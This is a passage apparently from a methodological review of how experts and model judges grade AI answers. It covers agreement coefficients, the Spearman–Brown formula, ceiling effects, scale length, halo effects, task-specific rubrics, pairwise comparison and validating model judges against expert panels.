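A low agreement coefficient has several possible causes, and more than one can be at work in the same study. Each leaves different traces:

| Possible cause | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Random error | Graders often change their own grades when they grade the same answers again |
| Vague anchors | Agreement rises after the researchers reword the anchors |
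| Little spread in quality | Most grades match or nearly match, and agreement rises when weaker answers are added |
| Uneven expertise | Some graders miss errors planted in answers, and accept the correction when they see it |
| Unsettled science | Graders split over claims that the research literature also disputes |
| Different values | Graders accept the same facts but consistently weigh them differently |

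The simplest of these checks is to have each grader score some of the answers twice, a few weeks apart. If psychiatrist A's two sets of grades differed from each other as much as they differed from C's, most of the disagreement would be noise. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot make this comparison because each psychiatrist graded every reply only once. Their pooled ICC of 0.269 means that about 27% of the variation in grades came from differences between the replies, and the other 73% came from a mix of different standards and ordinary inconsistency.

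Uneven expertise probably doesn't explain the psychiatrists' largest gap, which was between A and C on boundaries, since both specialise in children and adolescents. Unsettled science may have played a larger part, since psychiatrists have no laboratory test for a good reply and find suicide hard to predict even in patients they know. More research on outcomes might show which replies help, but it might not change anyone's mind about whether a chatbot should identify itself, because a psychiatrist can be sure of that while unsure whether a reply will help.

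Researchers who want to show that graders' principles explain their grades would ideally record those principles before the grading starts, as Jafari and colleagues recommend for future studies. They interviewed their own psychiatrists afterwards, when the psychiatrists may have found reasons for habits they had not thought about before. They also had only one psychiatrist with each outlook, so they cannot separate the effect of the outlook from the person's general severity. With five graders of each kind, they could check whether those who share an outlook agree more with one another than with the rest.

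Discussion can also help. A grader who overlooked a fact will often change the grade after hearing it, but one who grades by a different principle probably won't.

Training does not always produce close agreement, even when everyone accepts the same scale. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* cites earlier research in which people rating counselling sessions reached only fair agreement on some qualities after about 40 hours of training. Its own panel of 15 counselling experts had no practice session. The researchers averaged eight to ten experts' grades for each session and used the result as their standard, which they said was not free of error.

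### How averaging raises reliability

Averaging works well when disagreement is mostly random. Suppose each grade is the answer's real quality plus an error. Let Q be the variance in quality between answers and E the variance of the errors. The reliability of one grader, r, is the share of the total variance that comes from quality:

**r = Q / (Q + E)**

If k graders make independent errors, averaging their grades leaves Q unchanged but divides the error variance by k:

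**reliability of the average = Q / (Q + E/k) = kQ / (kQ + E)**

Setting the total variance to 1 makes Q equal to r and E equal to 1 − r. Substituting these gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

**reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)**

For the psychiatrists' pooled ICC of 0.269, the predicted reliability of the average of three graders is 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269), or 0.52, which matches the published figure. The table shows the predicted reliability of larger panels, both for the pooled grades and for boundaries, the quality with the lowest agreement.

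| Number of graders | All qualities pooled | Boundaries only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 42 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would therefore take about 11 psychiatrists for the pooled grades and about 42 for boundaries. By the same formula, a panel's average can be fairly stable even when its members barely agree. If the managers' mean correlation of 0.158 is treated as the reliability of one grader, the average of all 16 has a reliability of about 0.75. This is a rough estimate, because the formula was not designed for rank correlations with so many ties.

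Ulutaş and Pekmezci do not say whether their ICC of 0.89 describes one consultant or the average of both. If it describes the average, the ICC for one consultant works out to about 0.80, which is still high.

### What averaging cannot fix

The formula assumes that the graders' errors are independent. If all the graders make the same mistake about an answer, the formula counts that mistake as part of the answer's quality. In 1950, geneticists generally believed that human cells had 48 chromosomes, when the correct number is 46. Asking more of them would have made the average more stable without correcting it.

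The counselling study shows the same problem with model judges. Four of them scored the overall quality of the sessions on a five-point scale, and each scored them higher than the expert panel did, by an average of 1.17 to 1.93 points. Averaging all four would still leave the scores 1.5 points above the experts'. Running each judge more times would make its average steadier but no closer to the experts' average.

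When graders apply different rules, their disagreement is the most useful result, and averaging can also hide it. If A gives a reply a 4 for boundaries and C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which on the study's scale describes a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive. A developer who saw only the average might make the chatbot less directive, although A was satisfied and C wanted the reply to say that it came from an AI.

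## Where do five-point accuracy grades mislead?

An accuracy grade can mislead even when graders are careful and agree with one another. Some causes lie in the scale and others in how people read, and most have at least a partial remedy.

### When nearly every answer gets a 4 or a 5

A ceiling effect occurs when grades bunch at the top of the scale, so better answers no longer stand out. Suppose a model gets a 5 on 90% of the pharmacist's questions and a 4 on the rest. A newer model that makes no mistakes would raise the average only from 4.9 to 5, and no later model could score higher, even if its answers were better.

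*ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example, although its experts graded questions rather than answers. Language models used published chemistry papers to write multiple-choice questions, each asking which part of a molecule or reaction best explains an observed effect. A model judge kept only the questions that averaged at least 4 out of 5. Eight chemists then graded 600 of them on four qualities, such as whether the correct answer was unambiguous. Their mean grade was 4.53 and their average AC2 was 0.913, which the researchers take to show that the chemists applied the rubric consistently.

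Coin tosses would have produced slightly higher agreement. Suppose each chemist had given a 5 to a random 53% of the questions and a 4 to the others. The mean would still be 4.53. Two chemists would match on about half the questions and differ by one point on the rest, so the observed agreement with quadratic weights would be 0.969 and the chance agreement 0.467:

**AC2 = (0.969 − 0.467) / (1 − 0.467) = 0.94**

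The published 0.913 is therefore no evidence that the chemists could tell a better question from a worse one.

The study's results for 60 questions that the model judge had rejected are more informative. The chemists graded these without knowing about the rejection, and the mean fell to 3.68. The grade for whether a question required the picture of the molecule fell most, from 4.75 to 2.70. The chemists could evidently recognise weak questions using this scale, but the main sample contained hardly any.

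The chemists had also answered each question before seeing the source paper, and on average they got 73.3% right. All eight chose the official answer to 50 questions, while at most four did so for 36 others. Every question had an average quality grade of at least 4. A hard question can still be a good one, but the grades did not show the differences between questions that appeared in the chemists' answers.

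A researcher who expects most grades to be near the top of the scale can add harder questions, which may separate the models, and a few answers with known faults, to test the graders. Elangovan and colleagues warn that if questions are too hard, every model looks equally poor.

### Would seven or more points help?

A longer scale may not help graders distinguish between the best answers. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) describes the research on this as inconclusive. Most of that research concerns questionnaires in which people describe themselves.

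Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, had 3,434 Taiwanese pupils rate their interest in various activities. Different groups used scales with 5 to 101 points or a continuous line. The table shows the reliability of the results for the two types of interest with the lowest and highest reliability overall:

| Scale | Practical ("realistic") interests | Orderly ("conventional") interests |
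|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.626 | 0.803 |
| 7 points | 0.729 | 0.853 |
| 9 points | 0.765 | 0.870 |
| 20 points | 0.800 | 0.860 |
| 101 points | 0.835 | 0.887 |
| Continuous line | 0.841 | 0.902 |

Averaged over all six types of interest, the gains from adding points to the scale slowed sharply after about 7.6 points. The gains were smaller in the researchers' simulations, where going from five to seven points raised reliability from 0.840 to 0.848 in a test with 11 items and 200 people, and from 0.974 to 0.975 with 61 items. Extra points matter less when a test has many items, so they might matter more for a single accuracy grade. But graders need to share a standard, and the pupils did not, because they were reporting their own preferences.

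Studies of patient questionnaires also conflict on how many options to offer. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* cites one analysis that favoured four to six options and another that favoured 11. In *Comparison of two rating scales with the orofacial esthetic scale*, merging 11 points into five hardly lowered reliability but lost some information about how patients judged the look of their mouth and face.

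The closest evidence to expert grading comes from *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which twelve graduate students graded the same 150 items, including summaries and chatbot answers, on three scales. The ICC for the students' average grades was 0.957 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.941 from 0 to 10, and 0.953 from 0 to 100, which implies about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single student. Agreement was no higher on the longer scales, but the students could use fractions on all three, so the study compared numerical ranges more than how many grades were available.

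*PersistBench* (2026) chose a five-point scale for its model judges after testing scales with five to ten points. Three judges agreed exactly on 40% of items on the five-point scale, 33% on the seven-point scale and 13% on the ten-point scale. Shorter scales do better on this measure partly because judges are more likely to match by chance when there are fewer options.

Adding points to the scale helps only if graders can tell the new grades apart, which requires an anchor for each. For a panel that gives mostly 4s and 5s, splitting the 4 into "one trivial slip" and "several minor errors" would probably help more than adding points throughout the scale. Extra points can't separate two answers that contain no mistakes.

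### Three different answers that earn a 3

An accuracy grade combines the number of errors, their seriousness and often what is missing. On the protein scale, a pharmacologist could reasonably give a 3 to any of these answers about grapefruit and statins:

| Answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| "The sugar in grapefruit juice blocks the liver enzyme CYP2D6, so more simvastatin reaches the blood and may damage muscle." | Three errors, about the ingredient, the organ and the enzyme, but the warning is right |
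| "Grapefruit juice blocks the enzyme CYP3A4 in the gut wall, so more simvastatin reaches the blood. Doubling the dose makes up for this." | One error, which could seriously harm a patient |
| "Grapefruit juice affects an enzyme in the gut, which can change the level of some statins in the blood." | No errors, but it omits which statins, whether the level rises or falls, and why that matters |

The pharmacist could correct the first answer and expand the third, but the second would be dangerous if it reached a patient.

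*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* separates incorrect answers from incomplete ones because they need different fixes. A developer might reduce false statements by having the system check its figures and citations, and reduce omissions by prompting it for more detail.

Omissions can be as harmful as errors. In that study, a question-answering system described how engineers had tested microphones. It correctly named all four measurements but left out the conditions, such as the frequency and sound pressure used for calibration. The experts thought the description would mislead readers, because the results depend on those conditions.

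Separate grades for accuracy and completeness would distinguish the third grapefruit answer from the other two. To distinguish the first from the second, graders could also record the most serious error in each answer, which takes little time once they have found it.

### Fluent wording and the halo effect

People tend to think a statement is more likely to be true if it is easy to read. Elangovan and colleagues argue that this makes accuracy grades for chatbots unreliable. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right. A 1-to-5 scale does not force graders to check each claim, so they can grade a fluent answer on the good general impression it makes. This halo effect could lead researchers to conclude that a chatbot is as factually thorough as a doctor.

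Elangovan and colleagues selected 19 papers, most of them about ChatGPT, from leading medical and scientific journals to show how common such grading is. They counted nine that used a Likert-type scale for factual correctness or completeness, four that used one appropriately, to measure users' perceptions, and six that were unclear.

The count of nine papers is rough. It would be seven without the paper that used a questionnaire about service quality, with dimensions such as empathy, and the one that used a questionnaire about how easy a chatbot was to use. The count also measures only how often researchers used such scales, not how often fluent wording misled the graders.

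In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators recognised fewer errors as the answers became more fluent and plausible. Confident wording may have a similar effect. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposes that readers are more likely to believe a claim stated as plain fact, and that complex language can make its writer seem knowledgeable.

Specialists who grade answers in their own field may be less prone to these effects. In the study of visual field defects, accuracy and logic grades were only weakly correlated, whereas a strong halo effect would have made the correlation stronger. Researchers could test for the effect by having experts grade the same facts in plain and polished wording.

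Elangovan and colleagues also argue that ratings are unstable. They cite a 2020 paper by Jasberg and Sizov on recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products), in which 65% of users changed their rating when they saw the same item again shortly afterwards. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error*, a 2017 paper by the same two researchers, reported matching figures for film trailers. In that study, 35% of users rated consistently, about half used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more.

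In the trailer experiment, 67 online workers rated each trailer five times (*The Magic Barrier Revisited*, 2017). They used a five-star scale, and in the worst case only one in ten reproduced a rating exactly (*Assessment of Prediction Techniques*, 2017).

These results concern taste, which can vary with mood and has no reference answer. An expert grading a scientific answer can check facts, such as whether grapefruit juice blocks an enzyme. Five rounds also give people many chances to change their rating. Someone who gave their usual rating 81% of the time would give it in all five rounds only 35% of the time. The 65% is therefore a reason to have experts grade some answers twice, but not an estimate of how often they would change their grades.

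Recommender research also suggests that people repeat extreme ratings more consistently than middle ones. If the same holds for experts, a 3 is the least reliable grade.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend that graders check one factual claim at a time instead of rating truthfulness on a scale. Checking claims individually leaves less room for a general impression to influence the judgment, but they acknowledge that it cannot measure qualities of the whole text, such as coherence.

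### Errors that experts miss

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* tested what experts notice in nearly ideal conditions. Ten scientists and engineers, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, each chose three papers they had written and asked a question-answering system about them. They first commented freely on its answers. They then went through the answers again with a checklist of error types. The table shows how many of the ten reported each type:

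| Type of error | Reading freely | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Incomplete references | 2 | 3 |
| Invented page, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

All ten experts found misinterpretations of their work without the checklist, so the second column appears to count only new discoveries. But only one noticed invented citation details without it, and that was by chance, because the system had got the expert's own name wrong. With the checklist, eight reported such errors, although the paper's text names only five of them.

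An expert who grades without a checklist could therefore give a high accuracy grade to an answer with false references. These experts had written the papers in question, so graders who know a paper less well would probably miss more.

The study does not show how much of the improvement came from the checklist. Every expert used it second, so a second reading alone might have revealed some of the errors. The study also had no complete list of the errors in the answers, so nobody can calculate what share the experts missed. The system used Mixtral, an old model, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models. The finding about what experts overlook is less likely to be outdated.

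Expertise can also be narrower than a job title suggests. In ChemExplain, a professor with more than 15 years of experience correctly answered 94.1% of the questions within his own specialities but only 42.3% of the others, where guessing would have scored 25%. He decided which questions fell outside his field, and may have been more likely to put hard questions in that group. Even so, the gap suggests that graders should flag answers they feel unqualified to judge and leave the grade blank rather than guess.

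An assistant can easily check separately whether cited papers exist, which would leave the experts more time for errors that only they can recognise. For example, while developing the checklist, the researchers found an answer that expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of blade–vortex interaction, a source of helicopter noise. The rest of the explanation was consistent with the mistake, so it could have convinced a reader from another field.

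### The same answers, good on one scale and poor on another

The choice of scale can decide whether a study's conclusion is favourable. Riccio, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *Quality and Readability of ChatGPT Performance on Parkinson's Disease*, had three neurologists grade ChatGPT-4o's answers to 20 common questions from patients. They used three published scales:

| Scale | Range | Median grades for the 20 answers |
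|---|---|---|
| Modified DISCERN, for reliability | 0 to 5 | 13 were 2, six were 3 and one was 4 |
| Global Quality Score | 1 to 5 | 17 were 4 or 5 |
| Usefulness score | 1 to 7 | 18 were 5 or more |

The researchers concluded that the answers were "of good quality, but unreliable". Two answers got a 5 for quality from all three neurologists but had a median of only 2 for reliability. The answer with the highest reliability score was among the three with the lowest quality scores.

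This difference arises because the scales measure different things. Disagreement between the neurologists does not explain it, since they ranked the answers fairly similarly on each scale, with a Kendall's W of 0.74 for reliability and 0.65 for quality. Answers score higher on modified DISCERN if they include reliable sources, and ChatGPT provided these for only one of the 20 answers. The researchers had not asked it for sources, and they acknowledge that this may have lowered the scores. Asking for sources in the prompt might have changed the finding that the answers were unreliable.

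Neither scale measures accuracy alone. A true answer without sources can score low for reliability, and a well-organised answer with a mistake can score high for quality. The study's most direct evidence about accuracy came from a separate test, in which ChatGPT got 20 of 22 multiple-choice questions right. Readers should therefore check a scale's criteria instead of relying on its name. Researchers who report several scales should also state in advance which one will decide their main conclusion.

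Changing the grader can have a similar effect. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested whether language models describe data less faithfully when the data contradict known facts. The average loss of faithfulness was 0.049 points, about 1% of the scale, when the model Kimi K3 graded the descriptions, and 0.177 points when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview graded the same descriptions. The larger figure would have supported a much stronger conclusion. These graders were models, but two human panels with different standards could produce the same problem.

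### When a low grade records a disagreement

An expert may give a correct answer a low grade because it conflicts with the expert's own view. Geneticists in 1950, for example, would probably have marked down an answer that gave the correct number of human chromosomes.

Five-point accuracy grades mislead most when they are given to new ideas, because nobody has tested those ideas yet. A low grade for an untested claim is the grader's prediction, so researchers should not count it as an error until someone has tested the claim.

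The blind answers in ChemExplain suggest one way to tell a rival view from individual mistakes. On 414 of the 600 questions, two or three of the eight chemists chose a wrong option. If an official answer had a strong rival, these dissenters should have tended to choose the same wrong option. But on 321 of the 414 questions, they chose different ones. If "different" means that they did not all choose the same option, random choices among the three wrong options would produce almost exactly this result. Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that the dissenters mostly lacked knowledge and were not defending another explanation.

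Researchers could use the same idea with free-text answers by asking anyone who gives a low grade to write what the answer should have said. If the corrections differ, the graders may be unsure of the subject. If they all match, the answer either contains an error or conflicts with an established rival view, and checking the literature may show which. Where the literature is divided, graders need an option such as "disputed" so they do not have to express their doubt as a 2 or a 3.

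### Comparing grades across studies and years

A 4 in one study may not mean the same as a 4 in another. On the protein scale, it meant almost entirely right. In the life-cycle-assessment study, it was the top grade and meant "expert / better than human", and in the study of polycystic ovary syndrome it meant "excellent". Even when two studies define the grades the same way, one may have harder questions or stricter graders. An average of 4.2 on difficult questions could reflect a better model than an average of 4.6 on easy ones.

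Changing only the numbers on a scale can change the grades people give. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* reports that people chose the lower half of a scale less often when its points ran from −5 to +5 than when they ran from 0 to 10, with the same words at each end.

Model judges are not fully consistent across scales either. Li, Zhao and colleagues had six models grade the same items on all three scales and converted the scores to a common range. When the models judged how similar two sentences were, each model's scores on different scales agreed closely, with an average intraclass correlation (ICC) of about 0.94, but the average was only 0.74 for open-ended chatbot answers. Simply converting ten-point grades to five-point ones would therefore be unreliable for the kind of answer that experts usually grade.

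Two studies would be easier to compare if their panels graded some of the same answers. If the panels gave the same 30 answers averages of 3.8 and 4.3, readers would know that the graders could account for half a point of any difference between the studies. Yang, Sung and Chou used a similar design to connect their groups of pupils. Each group shared one scale with the next, so one group used nine- and ten-point scales, the next used ten- and 11-point scales, and so on.

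Accuracy grades also go out of date as new models replace the ones tested. Riccio and colleagues collected the models' answers in September 2025 and published the results in June 2026. On ChemExplain, whose questions have a fixed answer key, GPT-4o answered 68.1% correctly and the newer GPT-5.4 answered 78.6%. Old accuracy grades can still show how a scale behaves or how experts disagree, but they should not guide the choice of a current model.

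The graders' standards may change too. An answer that seemed impressive in 2023 might get a lower grade from someone used to better ones. A panel that grades a new model can check for this by also regrading some old answers and comparing those grades with the originals.

### What short scales do well

A short scale is still useful despite these problems. An expert who has read an answer can grade it in seconds, and the anchors can cover answers that no checklist writer foresaw. The chemists' grades clearly separated the accepted questions from the rejected ones.

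Short scales work best when the models differ widely, as they did in the hip-surgery study. Suppose the pharmacist compares two models on the same questions, and the difference between their grades on a question has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The pharmacist would need about 14 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of one point, and about 285 for a difference of 0.2 points. A small panel can therefore often separate a good model from a poor one in an afternoon, but ranking several good models may require reading more answers than a panel is willing to read.

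## Do other ways of grading work better?

Researchers who need more detail than a 1-to-5 grade gives, or more grades than a panel can supply, have four main alternatives. Studies often combine them, for example by having a language model apply a rubric that experts wrote.

| Method | What it fixes | What it costs | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific rubric | Shows which parts of an answer were right | Hours of expert work before grading starts | Errors and good points that its authors did not foresee |
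| Direct comparison | Removes differences in severity; can separate two answers that would both get a 5 | Two answers to read for each judgement | Whether either answer is correct |
| Model judge | Grades thousands of answers cheaply | A sample of expert grades to test it against | Mistakes it shares with the experts, and biases of its own |
| Experiment, calculation or proof | Does not rest on opinion | Anything from a second of computing to years in a laboratory | Questions that allow no such check |

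### Grading against a list of criteria

A task-specific rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question or type of task should contain. Graders mark each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used this method for 750 research tasks in the life sciences. The 173 scientists who set the tasks wrote 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. The project's guidelines required each criterion to cover a single claim, calculation, decision or constraint that graders could judge from the answer alone. An answer passed if it earned at least 70% of the points.

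The hospital pharmacist could write a much shorter rubric for the question "Why should people who take simvastatin avoid grapefruit juice?" The rubric separates the three earlier answers that could each get a 3 for accuracy. One blamed sugar, the wrong enzyme and the wrong organ, one advised doubling the dose, and one was true but vague:

| What the answer should contain | Points | Wrong enzyme | Double the dose | Vague |
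|---|---|---|---|---|
| The juice blocks the enzyme CYP3A4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The effect happens in the gut | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| More of the drug reaches the blood | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The extra drug may damage muscle | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No harmful advice | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Rubric total** | **10** | **7** | **6** | **3** |
| **Grade from 1 to 5** | | **3** | **3** | **3** |

The pharmacist can now see what each answer lacks, but the totals are questionable. The answer that could injure a patient gets twice as many points as the vague one. The answer with the wrong enzyme gets 70% despite three factual errors, partly because no criterion covers the false claim about sugar. The pharmacist could automatically fail answers that give harmful advice and deduct points for false statements, but an expert would still have to spot those statements.

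A rubric can also leave out good points. An answer might explain that grapefruit disables the enzyme for a day or more, so drinking the juice at a different time from the tablet does not help. That information would be useful to a patient but would earn no points here. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had this problem when grading models' plans for laboratory work. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink report in *Long-Form Tasks* that a plan wrongly gets a low score if it uses a valid approach missing from the rubric, and that experts need a long time to list every valid approach. An expert using a five-point scale could recognise that such an approach works.

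Even careful authors can write criteria that do not fit the question. Reviewers checked every LifeSciBench rubric for requirements that the question did not mention, but some remained. One task asks for the one or two most promising targeted therapies for a patient with cervical cancer, while its rubric gives points for five possible drug targets and for figures on each. The printed criteria add up to 76 points, and the paper omits the criteria on figures for four of the targets. If the figures for each of those four are worth as much as the figures for the fifth, the total is 100. An answer that covered only the two preferred treatments, and was right about everything else, would then get 73 and narrowly pass. An answer that recommended only one, as the question allows, would get 53 and fail.

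Adding up points can also hide a fatal omission. On a benchmark that OpenAI developed, the company's life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, earned 57.6% of the points on average but passed only 36.1% of the time. On 109 tasks it earned at least half the points but passed less than a fifth of the time, because an answer can contain many correct details and still lack something essential. Pencharz and colleagues therefore used a scale from 0 to 10 on which each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. A plan that lacks an essential component scores below 5, however good the rest is. They also added up partial credits, worth 1 to 4 points each, to distinguish a nearly complete plan from a poor one that lacks the same component.

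### Where the criteria come from

Experts can write grading criteria from memory or after seeing where real answers go wrong. *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) took the second approach for questions that members of the public had put to a climate chatbot. Forty climate researchers, mostly doctoral students and postdocs, and 17 people who run workshops on climate change wrote answers with AI assistance, compared answers in pairs and recorded why they preferred one. The model Gemini 2.5 Pro turned 8,654 such preferences into draft rubrics, which six senior academics revised.

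One question was about a set of simulations from the climate model CESM1. According to Gemini's notes on its draft, the answer with the most votes named the wrong version of the model's atmospheric component. That mistake might have gone unnoticed without written reasons for the votes. Because of it, the rubric treated technical accuracy separately from clarity.

Rubrics drawn from real answers suit those answers best. When Huebscher and colleagues removed the rubrics from their model judge's instructions, the ranking of the four leading models stayed the same, but the answers that people had written with AI help, the kind from which the rubrics came, fell from fifth place to last. The researchers conclude that their rubrics are "far from complete" and need updating as models improve. With the rubrics, the judge also often gave high scores to claims that matched them but had no source.

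Writing rubrics takes less expert time per task if researchers can reuse them. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) has one rubric for each of 11 types of task, such as summarising court cases or describing proteins. The rubric for court cases has 26 items and took more than ten hours of expert time, but it is used for 100 cases, so it took a little over six minutes per case. Each LifeSciBench rubric is used for only one task, and each task went through at least two rounds of expert review.

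Ruan and colleagues also show why a criterion should specify what an answer must say, not just the topic it must cover. For each item, one model extracted the relevant passages from the answer and from an expert's reference answer, and another model compared them. The answers addressed more than 67% of the items, but the best model scored only 26.8 out of 100 for matching the reference. Under a criterion such as "discusses the level of the drug in the blood", an answer would earn the point whether it said the level rises or falls.

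The published agreement figures do not show whether experts agree more when they use a rubric. In ExpertLongBench, Cohen's kappa was between 0.81 and 0.89 on four tasks, but both graders were language models. Where a task had no verifiable answer, LifeSciBench required at least 90% agreement among experts on what the rubric should contain, but this does not measure whether two people would apply it in the same way to a model's answer. The pharmacist could test whether a rubric increases agreement by having the same pharmacologists grade the same answers with and without one, a few weeks apart.

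### Choosing the better of two answers

In a direct comparison, graders read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A strict pharmacologist and a lenient one can agree on which answer is better even if they never give the same grade. Comparison can also separate two excellent answers that would both get a 5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky used the same idea in their alternative to averaging grades, in which readers estimated the chance that one writer was better than another.

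Researchers usually turn the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength:

**chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)**

Suppose model B's answers beat model A's on 15 of 20 questions. If A's strength is set to 1, B's is 3, because 3 / (1 + 3) is 75%. If model C beats B two times out of three, C's strength is 6. The formula predicts that C would beat A about 86% of the time, although nobody has compared them. With more models, software finds the strengths that best fit all the results. Many rankings convert these strengths to Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

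The prediction assumes that answers can be ranked on a single scale from worse to better, which is not always true. In CLINB, the preferences for many questions were circular, with answer A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. This can happen when some graders care most about accuracy and others about clarity.

Comparisons also take more reading. Six models form 15 pairs, so a grader comparing every pair on 20 questions makes 300 choices and reads two answers for each. Grading every answer from 1 to 5 would take the same grader 120 judgements. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't need every pair, but its ratings are less certain when some are left out.

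### What experts agree on when they compare

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, collected about 3,000 expert judgements of literature reviews on topics in AI. They matched 105 researchers to topics they knew and showed them two drafts at a time, without names and in random order. For each of five qualities, the researchers chose one draft, a tie or "both bad". The table shows how often two experts agreed, and how often two model judges agreed with each other:

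| Quality | Two experts | Two model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 0.833 | 0.783 |
| Support for claims | 0.556 | 0.747 |
| Structure | 0.639 | 0.747 |
| Suggestions for research | 0.556 | 0.739 |
| Overall utility | 0.861 | 0.747 |

Experts agreed well on which draft they would rather start from. They agreed much less on which draft's citations better supported its claims, which is the closest of the five qualities to accuracy. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Comparing drafts therefore gave a reliable overall preference but did not make it much easier to agree on the evidence.

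All the figures for experts match fractions with a denominator of 36 (0.861 is 31/36, for example), so they may come from only 36 pairs of judgements. If so, the 95% interval for overall utility would run from about 0.71 to 0.94.

Steen and Markert tested ranking against rating directly. Online workers either graded summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 or put five summaries of the same article in order, without ties. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for each method:

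| Quality | Grades from 1 to 7 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Repetition | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Ranking was more reliable for coherence, where the summaries differed clearly. For repetition, most grades were 7s because most summaries repeated nothing. Workers who had to rank five equally good summaries probably ordered them arbitrarily, and some complained that the task was difficult. The pharmacist would face the same problem with the penicillin question, which both models answered perfectly, so graders need to be able to declare a tie.

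Both methods gave consistent comparisons of the summarising systems once the researchers averaged over many workers. When they split the workers and articles into two halves, the system scores from the two halves correlated at 0.91 to 0.98. Ranking reached a stable result in less working time for coherence, but it needed more effort to match the other method for repetition.

A comparison shows which answer is better, but not whether either is correct. Suppose one model claims that grapefruit juice lowers the level of simvastatin in the blood, and another correctly claims that it raises the level but names the wrong enzyme as the cause. A pharmacologist would choose the second answer, and that model could top the ranking without ever being fully right. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting how often graders chose "both bad", or by including answers from human experts as a benchmark.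 Zhao and colleagues included drafts by people. When graders picked a winner between one of these and an AI system's answer, they chose the human draft 77% of the time. Readers can learn more from this figure than from an Elo rating, although newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

### Testing a model judge against experts

A model judge can use a scale, a rubric or comparisons to grade far more answers than any panel can. Researchers test a model judge by having it grade the same sample of answers as experts, then measuring how far apart the grades are. If the pharmacologists' average grades for three answers are 3.67, 5 and 2, and the judge gives 4, 5 and 3, the average gap is 0.44 points, or 11% of the distance from 1 to 5.

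*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, measured such gaps on several sets of answers, including 235 school essays that experts had graded from 1 to 6. GPT-4o, given the experts' rubric in a single prompt, had an average gap of 12%. Three administrative assistants who graded some of the same essays had a gap of 16%. The researchers estimate that model grading can cost less than a thousandth as much as grading by non-experts like these. They did not test whether a model could replace an individual expert.

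They also had a language model split the essay rubric into smaller criteria with separate weights, which raised GPT-4o's gap to 16%. This is not strong evidence against task-specific rubrics, because a language model wrote the smaller criteria and the experts had given each essay one overall grade, which gave an advantage to a judge that did the same.

A small average gap can be meaningless if most of the grades are the same. If experts gave 90% of the answers a 5 and the rest a 4, a program that always printed "5" would be off by an average of only 0.1 points. The test sample therefore needs enough weak answers to show whether the judge can recognise them.

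Pencharz and colleagues had a model judge grade each plan ten times and used the median score, but a median cannot correct leniency that appears in all ten grades. In their case study, experts rechecked some of the plans that the judge considered workable and lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. The judge had often overlooked a requirement to name a specific material. The experts rechecked only plans that had scored well, so they could not find good plans that the judge had wrongly failed. The judge also could not check facts, and it sometimes gave credit for information that was not in the plan.

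Two judges that agree may share a bias. In the literature-review study, two model judges agreed on about three-quarters of comparisons for every quality. Yet one of them, a Qwen model, ranked human drafts eighth out of ten for overall utility, while the experts ranked them first. The correlation between its ranking and the experts' was only 0.467. With equally simple instructions, the correlation was 0.770 for GPT-5.4 and 0.809 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding examples of experts' decisions to the instructions raised Qwen's correlation to 0.792. Researchers therefore need to test their chosen judge and prompt on the kinds of answers they plan to grade.

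### Why matching the experts is not enough

A judge that reproduced the experts' average grades perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. In 1950, when biologists generally believed that humans had 48 chromosomes, it would have marked down the correct answer, 46. Dev and colleagues treat expert grades as the truth when they calculate the gaps, but they warn that human graders make errors.

A model judge that disagrees with experts may still be right. In CLINB, the climate researchers ranked GPT-5 last of five sources of answers, while the model judge ranked it first. The senior academics reviewed 72 of the disputed comparisons and mostly agreed with the judge. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that the researchers had become used to Gemini's style while writing and comparing answers, and so disliked GPT-5's terse, mathematical style.

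This explanation is plausible, but the senior academics were not fully independent of the judge, because they had approved the rubrics it used. Their ratings also had margins of error of more than 100 points. A panel that had no part in writing the rubrics would have been a fairer check, although its ratings would still have been opinions.

### Checking by calculation, experiment or proof

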